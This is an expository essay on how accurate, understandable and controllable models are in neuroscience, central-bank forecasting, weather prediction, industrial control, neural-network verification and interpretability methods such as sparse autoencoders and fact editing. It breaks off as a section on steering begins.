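They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The table compares six analyses with the facts. The first comes from earlier work on part of the chip.

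| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | Some transistors matter for only one game | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors are "tuned" to brightness | The tuned transistors shown have no direct link to brightness |
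| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* not the reverse | Each affects the other |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little about how it computes |

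Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. At most 385 others stopped some games but not all. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong does a simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, that the other games happened not to need while starting up, so it would be misleading to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

A transistor that seems to do nothing can also mislead, because if two parts back each other up, only disabling both reveals what they do. Testing every pair on this chip would take about 6.2 million experiments, and testing every combination about $10^{1056}$. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, notes that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can grow exponentially with its size. So even a researcher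 who can disable any part can try only a tiny share of the possible experiments.

The simulation matched its target's behavior and internal workings, and the researchers could change any part of it, yet these standard methods did not lead them to understand how it worked. This doesn't show that faithfulness rules out understanding, because the methods missed the engineers' description of registers and instructions, a causal abstraction that works almost perfectly. That description is much shorter than the wiring diagram, and programmers use it to control the chip without knowing about its transistors.

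Better experiments might have come closer to explaining how the chip works. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. But a brain may not have an equally neat description, since, unlike the chip, it wasn't designed to have one.

### Images that drive chosen neurons

Control can also come before understanding. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a deep neural network to design images meant to put neurons in a monkey's V4, a middle stage of the visual system, into a chosen state. The network's internal activity predicted how each neuron would respond to an image. A computer repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels to bring the predicted responses closer to the goal. The researchers then showed the monkey the finished image and recorded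 how its neurons responded.

Bashivan and colleagues report independent control of whole groups of recording sites, even sites with overlapping receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene that it responds to. Brightening a patch that two neurons both respond to may excite both, so exciting only one requires a model of how their preferences differ. They called this control unprecedented, though not yet perfect, and expected more accurate networks to improve it. If they are right, faithfulness and controllability increase together in this case.

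*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) tested images designed to differ from a neuron's preferred image while preserving its response. Control images produced only 55% as much activity on average, even though they were closer to the preferred image pixel by pixel. Only about a fifth of neurons showed this difference individually after a correction for multiple tests.

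DiCarlo told MIT News that the network was useful whether or not anyone understood how it worked. According to Chirimuuta's *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), Bashivan and colleagues went further in their paper and suggested measuring understanding by how well an experimenter can control the brain. Chirimuuta objects that this merely changes the meaning of "understanding".

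The proposal has the advantage that people can't pass the test just by feeling that they understand. Starbuck's satisfying theory, which explained data that was missing two minus signs, would probably have failed it. But control is too easy to achieve without knowledge. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), researchers showed monkeys computer-generated images and scored each one by how fast a chosen neuron fired. A search algorithm used the scores to propose the next set of images. This feedback loop requires no model of the neuron. If steering a neuron were enough to understand it, a person could understand a neuron by running this search without ever looking at the results.

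A defender could reply that only control planned in advance should count. Bashivan and colleagues' method would meet that standard, but the computer does the planning. A person could not work out which image would excite a given neuron by inspecting the network's millions of connections, so the network fails the practical test of comprehensibility even though it predicts and controls well.

That failure could limit control in new situations. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to give the force of gravity, the law implied by its answers changed with the sample of data. Engineers can use Newton's law to plan a rocket's flight, but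 they could not use the network for this. Similarly, a network that predicts how neurons respond to pictures might help little in working out what a drug would do to those neurons.

### Chirimuuta's argument from decoders

Chirimuuta argues for a division between prediction and understanding much like Krakauer's, and her main evidence is the history of decoders. These are programs that turn recordings from the brain's motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. The earliest one she discusses, the population vector algorithm of 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and fires less as the intended direction turns away from it. The decoder adds up the preferred directions:

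$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is an arrow in neuron $i$'s preferred direction and $r_i$ is how far its firing rate is above or below average. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 30 times a second more than average, and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times a second more, the predicted movement is 18 degrees left of straight down. It is easy to see that more firing from the second neuron would turn the predicted movement further left.

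The algorithm also wrongly assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread. Suppose two neurons prefer "right", and "left", "up" and "down" are each preferred by one neuron. When a person intends to move up and to the right at 45 degrees, the decoder gives 34 degrees. Chirimuuta notes that this kind of bias matters less when the decoder produces movements in real time, presumably because the user can see and correct the error.

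Later decoders used a Kalman filter, which keeps the relation between firing and movement linear but smooths out noise by combining each new reading with a prediction of where the movement is going. The third generation uses recurrent neural networks, which learn the relation from data. In laboratory comparisons, they produced faster and more accurate movements than a Kalman filter and were less affected by day-to-day changes in the recordings. However, their builders can't describe how the predicted movement depends on a neuron's firing.

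She finds the same sequence in models of vision. Early models added up the light in different parts of a neuron's receptive field. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs, which deep networks handle much better.

Chirimuuta, adapting a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, counts a model as intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. She names four features that help: scientists can draw the model as a circuit, its assumptions are explicit, it is linear, and they know the function that connects its inputs to its outputs. The early models have all four features, which the networks lack.

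Chirimuuta thinks this trade-off is permanent. Even if someone could write out a trained network's function, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the early equations, so nobody could see its consequences at a glance. She is claiming a Levins trade-off, since she says no model of these neurons is both highly intelligible and highly accurate. She doesn't extend the claim to all of science, but expects the trade-off where a system has complicated nonlinear relations and scientists want predictions outside the simplified conditions of a laboratory.

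The argument holds only if accurate models have to be complicated. Three generations of decoders can't show that, because they are only the decoders people happened to build.

### Understanding through false models

Chirimuuta argues that a false model can help people understand the brain because understanding is non-factive, meaning that it doesn't require belief in a true or nearly true explanation. On this view, understanding is a skill in using theories, or a benefit that people get from simplifications because the full truth is too complicated to grasp. Bonini's paradox implies that a complete copy of a brain would be no easier to understand than the brain itself. Researchers kept using the population vector after finding that its assumptions were wrong, because it was true enough for some purposes.

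Only part of her conclusion depends on this account. People can comprehend a false model, so on any theory of understanding, the early decoders could be easier to follow and less accurate. But someone who thinks understanding requires truth could say that neither the false model nor the opaque network provides any understanding of the motor cortex, so none is lost when accuracy improves.

The non-factive account also needs a way to distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding. The "true enough" standard can do this only if someone states the model's purpose and checks its predictions for that purpose. Understanding then still depends partly on the model's accuracy, but over a narrower range of inputs.

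*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) questions whether, and how, the criterion applies to neuroscience. Philosophers developed it for sciences such as physics, whereas neuroscience has no fundamental theory from which researchers derive their models.

### An interpretable decoder that beats networks

Newer decoders weaken Chirimuuta's case in the same field she based it on. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* (Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues, 2025) introduces a decoder called MINT, which stores the typical paths that the activity of a population of neurons follows during known movements. Given new recordings, MINT finds the most likely point on or between these paths and reads off the matching movement. It beat neural networks and other flexible methods in 37 of 42 comparisons, and it beat the older interpretable methods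 every time.

Perkins and colleagues also tested an assumption that Chirimuuta calls reasonable, that more accurate predictions come from matching the brain's computation more closely. They simulated a network whose output was a weighted sum of the activity of 1,200 neurons. With all the neurons, a decoder that also used a weighted sum scored 0.982 out of 1, slightly better than MINT's 0.968. With only 5% of the neurons, the weighted-sum decoder scored 0.773 and MINT scored 0.967. In practice researchers can record only a fraction of the neurons involved, so the decoder with the more faithful form may predict less accurately.

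These comparisons used stored recordings, so no user could correct a decoder's errors as they happened. The networks also did better on one set of reaches to random targets. MINT is interpretable mainly in that its assumptions are explicit. Its paths can be drawn, but a person can't tell as easily as with the population vector how one neuron's extra firing will change the movement.

### Compact models of the visual cortex

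Work on vision shows more clearly how much accuracy a simpler model loses. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) showed mice tens of thousands of images and recorded from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They started with a large network and removed parts for as long as it still predicted well. They scored models by the share of the variation in responses that they predicted, after excluding noise.

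| Model of mouse V1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Edge detectors | 21% |
| Linear model with a simple nonlinear output | 31% |
| Network with one layer | 61% |
| Network with two layers | 71% |
| Separate small network for each neuron | 71% |
| Network with four layers | 73% |

The small networks, which Du and colleagues call minimodels, have 16 filters in the first layer and an average of 32 in the second. With an average of just seven filters in the second layer, the minimodels for monkey neurons scored 56%, the same as a four-layer network and better than the 50% of the best earlier model.

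Minimodels also helped to explain how some V1 neurons respond similarly to different patches of the same texture, such as two pieces of a photograph of gravel. In the minimodels, this ability appeared almost entirely at the last step, which combines different features from across an area of the image, rather than building up gradually over several stages as many researchers would expect. Du and colleagues therefore predict that the inputs to a real V1 neuron show little of this ability. New sensors may let researchers check this.

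Chirimuuta could reply that a minimodel is still harder to follow than a sum of light, and the table does still show a Levins trade-off. But most of the simplification loses only two percentage points. The population remains complicated. Du and colleagues found no apparent groups of neurons with similar second layers, so a person who understood one neuron's minimodel would still have thousands more to understand.

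Simplification has also worked further along the visual system, in V4. WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* reports on *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, which Cowley and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026. They began with a model of about 60 million variables, trained on data from macaques. They cut it to about 10,000 variables by removing redundant parts and using techniques like those that compress digital photos, and it performed nearly as well. The smaller model was simple enough for them to see what its artificial neurons were doing. Some responded to strong edges and curves, like those of fruit arranged in a shop, and others only to small dots, which may help monkeys notice eyes.

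The opaque model was a useful step here towards the comprehensible one. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) had used a deep network in a similar way to work out how the retina signals departures from what it predicts. Compression may even improve accuracy. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025), some compressed models predicted human brain scans better than the original did in some visual areas.

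The loss may be larger in areas that respond to whole categories of object. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) presents an interpretable model of human brain scans and compares it with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The two were about equally accurate for early visual areas. For the later areas of the ventral visual cortex, the interpretable model scored 0.317 and AlexNet 0.391, a loss of about a fifth. The best earlier interpretable model had scored 0.256, so the new one closes almost half of the gap with AlexNet. AlexNet dates from 2012, though, and a newer network might widen the gap.

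## The record of models in use: economic policy, weather and engineering

The compact models of the visual cortex had to satisfy only researchers, but central banks, weather services and engineers have to make decisions based on their models. Some of these users publish records of how well their models have performed.

The economist Adrian Pagan's *Report on modelling and forecasting at the BoE*, a 2003 review for the Bank of England, includes a curve, or frontier, showing the trade-off between theoretical and empirical coherence in economic models. Theoretical coherence means that people can explain a model's results using an agreed account of how the economy works. Empirical coherence is how well the model explains the economy's history. One end of the curve has theoretical models that nobody has compared with data. The other has models that fit every quirk in the data but give results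 that nobody can interpret. Pagan placed five kinds of model between these extremes, listed here from the most theoretical to the closest fit.

| Kind of model | Where its equations come from |
|---|---|
| Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) | Households and firms make the best choices they can, given what they expect |
| Incomplete DSGE | Much the same theory, with some rules of thumb and simpler shocks |
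| Type II hybrid | Theory gives the economy's long-run path, and data show how it returns to that path |
| Type I hybrid | Looser long-run relations, such as consumption being a fixed share of income, with data for the rest |
| Vector autoregression | Past values of all the variables predict each one, with little theory |

The axes roughly match comprehensibility and faithfulness. However, theoretical coherence depends on what the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, believes about the economy, so a model that clearly expressed a mistaken belief would still score well on it. Pagan also acknowledged that the frontier cannot be located precisely, so his curve reflects an expert's judgement rather than measurements.

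He used it to criticise the Bank's main model, a Type I hybrid, which he judged to be inside the frontier. Its equations for prices, wages and consumption did not match history well, and he thought a model with clearer theory could fit the data just as well. But he did not yet have evidence on how well the Bank's planned replacement fitted the data.

Pagan thought the curve had moved outward over time, often because of faster computers. Some theoretical models that matched the data reasonably well in 2003 would have been impossible to solve 20 years earlier. A record of models in use can therefore prove that a combination of merits is achievable, but not that a better one is impossible.

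### The Lucas critique

Neither of Pagan's axes measures whether a model can reliably guide economic policy. By the late 1960s, economists had built models with hundreds and sometimes thousands of equations, which seemed to work well until their forecasts deteriorated in the early 1970s. Some economists blamed the oil shocks of 1973 and the models' poor treatment of supply. Others accepted the economist Robert Lucas's argument, now known as the Lucas critique, that people change their expectations when policy changes, so a relation found under one policy may fail under another.

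Suppose that unemployment $u$ depends on the gap between inflation $\pi$ and the inflation that people expected, $\pi^e$, all in percent:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

For years, inflation varies a little around 2% and everyone expects 2%. During that time, the simpler relation $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ fits the data exactly and gives perfect forecasts. A policymaker who wants 4% unemployment concludes that inflation should be 4%. But once inflation moves away from 2%, people start to expect the previous year's rate.

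| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment forecast by the simple relation | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

The policy works for a year. After that, the policymaker has to keep raising inflation to hold unemployment at 4%, because using the simple relation to set policy made it fail.

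The full equation would have predicted this, but no one could have shown from the old data that it was better, because expectations had never changed. The only reason to prefer it was theory, which could also have been wrong. If people had believed an announcement of the new policy, they would have expected 4% inflation immediately, and unemployment would not have fallen even in the first year.

Pagan reports that most academic models assumed that people expect what the model predicts. These models failed to match how the economy moved over time, so central banks added rules of thumb. He also notes growing doubt that actual policy changes are big enough for the Lucas critique to matter much. Understanding a model's theory therefore helps with control only if the theory correctly identifies what stays the same when policy changes.

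### Several models at one bank

Central banks respond by keeping several models, as Levins recommended to biologists. In the *Bank's response to the Pagan report*, the Bank of England accepted that theory and fit to data inevitably conflict, and defended its "suite of models". According to *Forecast combination and the BoE suite of statistical forecasting models*, the suite ranges from purely statistical models to theoretical ones that use no data. Special models can also cover effects that the main model doesn't, such as the effect of the September 11 attacks on costs.

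A bank that keeps several models can make different trade-offs for different questions, but when the models disagree, someone has to decide which to follow. Even with one model, the Bank's staff adjusted the forecasts to correct for past errors and anticipated problems. Outsiders may find these judgements harder to check than a model's equations.

Two decades after Pagan's review, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, for another, published as Bernanke (2024), *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. King's College London's *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process* reports that he recommended "replacing or, at a minimum, thoroughly revamping" the Bank's existing model, COMPASS. He also called for modern software and significantly more staff time for maintaining models. Pagan had similarly warned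 that building a new model might have taken resources from maintaining the old one. Even if a model's theory is clear, people can't correct its errors without time to work on it.

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2026) found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite large errors in recent years, so those errors alone don't show that its models were bad. But the comparison tested the models' predictions, not their use for policy advice. The Bank's *Learning from forecast errors* describes how the Bank increasingly supplements its forecasts with scenarios. The Lucas critique applies to scenarios that project what would happen under a different policy.

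### Learned weather models in operation

The atmosphere doesn't respond to forecasts, so weather services can rely on a good predictor without worrying about the Lucas critique. Their traditional models solve physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Newer models are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run both physics-based and learned models since 2025. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, describes its learned ensemble, which produces 51 forecasts at a time to show the range of likely outcomes. The network has 229 million parameters and was trained on data from 1979 to 2023. Its grid points are about 30 kilometres apart, compared with 9 for the physics-based ensemble.

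The learned models are more accurate on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the learned models' errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% smaller. Their rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. But when Lang and Magnusson compared forecasts with measurements from weather stations, the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting surface wind. The learned models predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but tended to underestimate their strength.

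Not all learned models have this weakness. The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of the 2025 Atlantic hurricanes. The Center's track forecasts beat most models, but Google DeepMind's were slightly better for the first three days. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind also had the best forecasts of storm strength for most periods.

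*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which supplied forecasts to the Center from June 2025. The system was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data, and it predicts storm strength better than specialised physics-based models with much finer grids. This suggests that other learned models predict storms that are too weak at least partly because of their training data.

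### Weather beyond the training data

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested learned models on weather that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017. The data for 2020 alone contained 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately. Most of the learned models predicted temperature better overall than ECMWF's physics-based model, but the physics-based model was better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

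Each of these models gave a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, for which the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day's high is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, and the record is 38°C. The average is 35°C, so the model forecasts no record even though there is a 50% chance of one. The other two, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median. A median forecast also misses any record with less than a 50% chance.

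In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which can show how likely a record is. They used forecasts for 2022 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind. They scored each ensemble by the squared difference between the probability it gave to a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. The table shows how much each ensemble reduced this error three days ahead, and how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

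| Ensemble | Reduction in error on heat records | Records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction is a formula with six coefficients for each place and lead time. With it, the physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as the learned ensembles, but only because it forecast too many. Three days ahead, the corrected ensemble forecast about 39% more records than occurred.

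The comparison also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but only 317,268 are in both. The learned ensembles were clearly better when Wessel and colleagues used one reconstruction, but not consistently better with the other. They were also better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. This is fairly strong evidence that learned models can forecast record heat, but the study covered one year and did not test record cold or wind.

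The use of average or median forecasts may not fully explain Zhang and colleagues' results. They also varied the temperature or wind speed at which a forecast counted as predicting a record, which should partly compensate for forecasts that are too mild, and the physics-based model still did better.

A local record can also be an easy test, because a record temperature in London might be ordinary in Madrid, and a learned model could have trained on similar weather there. Gray swans, which *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* defines as extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record, are a harder test. Zhang and colleagues note that one learned model predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar events in other regions. If a storm is stronger than any in the training data worldwide, the model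 has no equally strong example to learn from.

Evidence on cyclones is mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 forecast storm positions more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. The peak winds it forecast were too weak, but it largely reproduced the physical relation between stronger winds and lower pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. Most of these storms were within the range of past weather, though. A cleaner test would be to retrain the model without the strongest storms and see whether it can still predict them.

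Predicting the effects of an intervention is a different problem from forecasting. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model until the storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. The simulated storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They found similar changes for four other hurricanes. This shows that a simulated storm can be controlled, but nobody can rerun the real one to check whether the atmosphere would have responded the same way.

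### Who understands a weather model

Meteorologists can read the equations of a physics-based model and explain why each is there, but they can't always explain its forecasts. Lang and Magnusson report that researchers were still investigating why ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had underestimated a French heatwave in April 2025.

Developers of learned weather models understand how the models are trained better than how they calculate a forecast. They can trace the blurred forecasts of some early models to the squared-error training objective, and they fixed the blurring by changing that objective. But no one can identify an equation for a storm in a model with 229 million parameters.

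The learned models also depend on the physics-based ones. They train on reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with physics-based forecasts, and most start their forecasts from an estimate of current weather made the same way. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast directly from observations instead. For now, the aim is to combine the strengths of both approaches rather than replace physics-based models, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026). An organisation can therefore have accurate forecasts and a readable theory of the weather even if no single model provides both.

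### Rough models in industrial control

Most industrial control loops, such as those that regulate temperature, pressure or flow, use much simpler models than these. The usual controller responds to the current error and the sum of past errors, and many also respond to how fast the error is changing.

Suppose an engineer wants to control the temperature of a tank with a steam valve. The engineer opens the valve by 10 percentage points and watches. Nothing happens for a minute. The temperature then rises, covers about 63% of its total change in the next 10 minutes, and ends up 5 degrees higher. This test takes less than an hour and gives a model with three numbers: a gain of 0.5 degrees per point, a delay of 1 minute and a response time of 10 minutes. A common tuning rule turns them into

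$$u(t) = 10\,e(t) + \int_0^t e(s)\,ds$$

Here $e$ is how many degrees too cold the tank is, $u$ is the change in the valve's position in percentage points, and time is in minutes. If the tank is one degree too cold, the valve opens by 10 points at once and by another point for each minute the tank stays that cold.

The sum keeps changing until the gap is zero, so if the temperature settles, it settles exactly on the target. Feedback based only on the current error, as in the earlier example with a gain of 1.5, leaves a small error. The rough model only has to be accurate enough to keep the loop stable. If the tank otherwise behaves as described, either the true gain or the true delay could be about three times the measured value before the temperature began to swing out of control.

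The model leaves out nearly everything about the tank, including its shape and contents. But an operator can understand and adjust the controller, and a more faithful model would take longer to build and might go out of date as the equipment aged. For this task, low faithfulness does little harm, and the controller is effective. This approach works less well when delays are long, many loops affect each other or a mistake is irreversible.

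### Proving what an unreadable network will do

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, relies on a very large table of advice that its designers calculated in advance. For each combination of positions, speeds and directions, the table gives the best advice, such as turning left, turning right or doing nothing. To save memory, researchers trained small neural networks to imitate the table.

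A table like this grows quickly. If seven numbers describe an encounter and each can take 20 values, the table needs $20^7$ rows, or 1.28 billion. A network with 10,000 parameters would have one parameter for every 128,000 rows. Compressing the table into a network makes the description much shorter but harder to understand and correct. A person can look up a row of the table and correct it without affecting the others, whereas changing one parameter of a network can change its advice in many situations.

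Formal verification makes up for part of this loss. A program tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range, rather than testing the network on examples. For ACAS Xu, one such property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

A toy network shows how such a proof works. Its only input is the distance $x$ to another aircraft in kilometres, and it gives a warning whenever its output $s$ is above zero:

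$$s = \max(0,\, 5 - x) - 2\max(0,\, x - 3)$$

Suppose the property is that it always warns at distances of up to 3.5 kilometres. Each $\max$ is a unit that is either off, with an output of zero, or on. Over this range the first unit is always on, which leaves two cases:

- From 0 to 3 kilometres, the second unit is off, so $s = 5 - x$, which is at least 2.
- From 3 to 3.5 kilometres, the second unit is on, so $s = 11 - 3x$, which is at least 0.5.

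The output is above zero in both cases, so the property holds at every distance in the range. Testing could not establish this, because the range contains infinitely many distances. If the range went up to 4 kilometres, the proof would fail and the program would return a counterexample, because at 4 kilometres $s$ is −1 and there is no warning.

The difficulty is the number of cases, since a network with 300 such units has $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of on and off. Verification programs save time by ruling out many combinations at once, as the toy proof did when it showed that the first unit was always on. The time a proof takes therefore depends on the property and the range of inputs as well as the size of the network. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the number of units.

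People can use these proofs to find errors in a network without being able to read it, but they have to decide which properties to check. A proof about the network doesn't show that the original table gave good advice, that the sensors are accurate or that the aircraft will respond as expected. A counterexample shows where the network fails but doesn't show which parameters to change. Engineers can retrain the network on counterexamples, but this may break a property they had already proved, so they have to run the proofs again.

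## Experiments on explaining and steering neural networks

Researchers can study how a network works inside to find out which parameters to change when it gives bad advice. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can measure every number in a network exactly, change any of them and repeat an experiment perfectly, none of which is possible with a brain. They can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is, how simple it is and how much control it gives, all on the same network.

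### Splitting activity into features

At each layer, a network's activity is a list of numbers, one per neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks store each concept as a direction, or pattern, across many neurons, which lets them represent more concepts than they have neurons.

Suppose two neurons store three concepts, A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activity falls by the same amount for B and C, so that neuron alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

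A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover such directions. Researchers build and use one as follows:

1. Record a layer's activity $x$ while a language model processes a large amount of text.
2. An encoder gives a score to each of many candidate features, usually far more than there are neurons, and sets scores below a threshold to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction $\hat x$.
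4. Training adjusts the directions and the encoder to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

5. People or another language model look at the text that activates each feature and give the feature a label.

Here $z$ is the list of scores, $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero scores, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active feature. In the example, suppose the activity is (−1, 1.74), and the encoder scores each concept by how far the activity points in its direction, giving −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative scores to zero leaves only B, and the decoder returns (−1, 1.74) exactly. But if A and B are both present with a strength of 1, the activity is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives each a score of 0.5, so the reconstruction is half as large as it should be.

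The penalty is meant to give the directions a stable meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without it, a rotated pair of directions could reconstruct the activity equally well. If examples tend to activate one feature at a time, most rotations would spread each example over several features, so the penalty rules them out.

A feature is worth including only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, omitting a feature that would reduce the error by 0.09 gives the autoencoder a lower loss, even if that feature matters to the model's next output. Raising $\lambda$ therefore shortens the description and increases the error, producing a frontier much like Rao's. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the most interpretable features usually occur at intermediate sparsity, because too little sparsity mixes concepts together and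 too much discards information.

### The cost of the unexplained part

A small error in reconstructing a language model's activity can have a large effect on its output. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore measures both how much of the variation in activity the reconstruction captures and how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activity.

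*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the second measure as "loss recovered". A score of 0 conventionally means the reconstruction is no better than deleting the activity, and 1 means the model predicts as well as it did originally. The table shows results for autoencoders trained on different amounts of data.

| Share of the full training data | Active features | Loss recovered | Automated interpretability score | Removing a spurious correlation |
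|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 340 | 0.948 | 0.687 | 0.120 |
| 5% | 331 | 0.954 | 0.712 | −0.259 |
| 10% | 300 | 0.954 | 0.744 | −0.085 |
| 100% | 279 | 0.958 | 0.763 | −0.154 |

Even with a score of 0.958, someone who studies only the features can be studying a noticeably worse model. Suppose a model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right next word, is normally 3 and rises to 10 without the layer's activity. Recovering 95.8% of the difference leaves a loss of 3.29, so the model typically gives the right word a probability about a quarter lower than the original model would.

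With more training data, the autoencoders used fewer features, lost less of the model's performance and became easier to interpret by the automated score, so the ones trained on less data were inside the frontier. Control did not improve in the same way. The last column gives results from another test in the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025), which checks whether disabling a few features (20 here) removes a misleading association from a classifier. Only the autoencoder trained on the least data had a positive score. The scores vary too erratically to show that more data harms control, but they give no sign that it helps.

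Autoencoders with similar scores can contain different features. A list of features is therefore one possible description of a network, much as each of Levins's two formulas was a reasonable measure of niche breadth.

### Locating a fact and changing it

If researchers know where a network stores a fact, they might expect to change the fact most easily there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with a method called causal tracing:

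1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which was 0.923 in one example.
2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

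They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer, to make the model give a false answer. They tried this at each of nine layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, editing worked slightly worse for the facts that tracing had located there.

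ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

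They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place may override what the model stored in another. Tracing may therefore correctly show where the information is without showing the best place to intervene. Tracing still helped ROME's designers by drawing attention to the model's activity at the last word of the subject, which turned out to be a good place to edit. The experiments covered only simple facts in short English prompts and used no model larger than GPT-J.

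### Steering compared with prompting

Steering changes a network's activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Someone who has found a feature for baseball could increase its activation and see whether the model starts writing about baseball.

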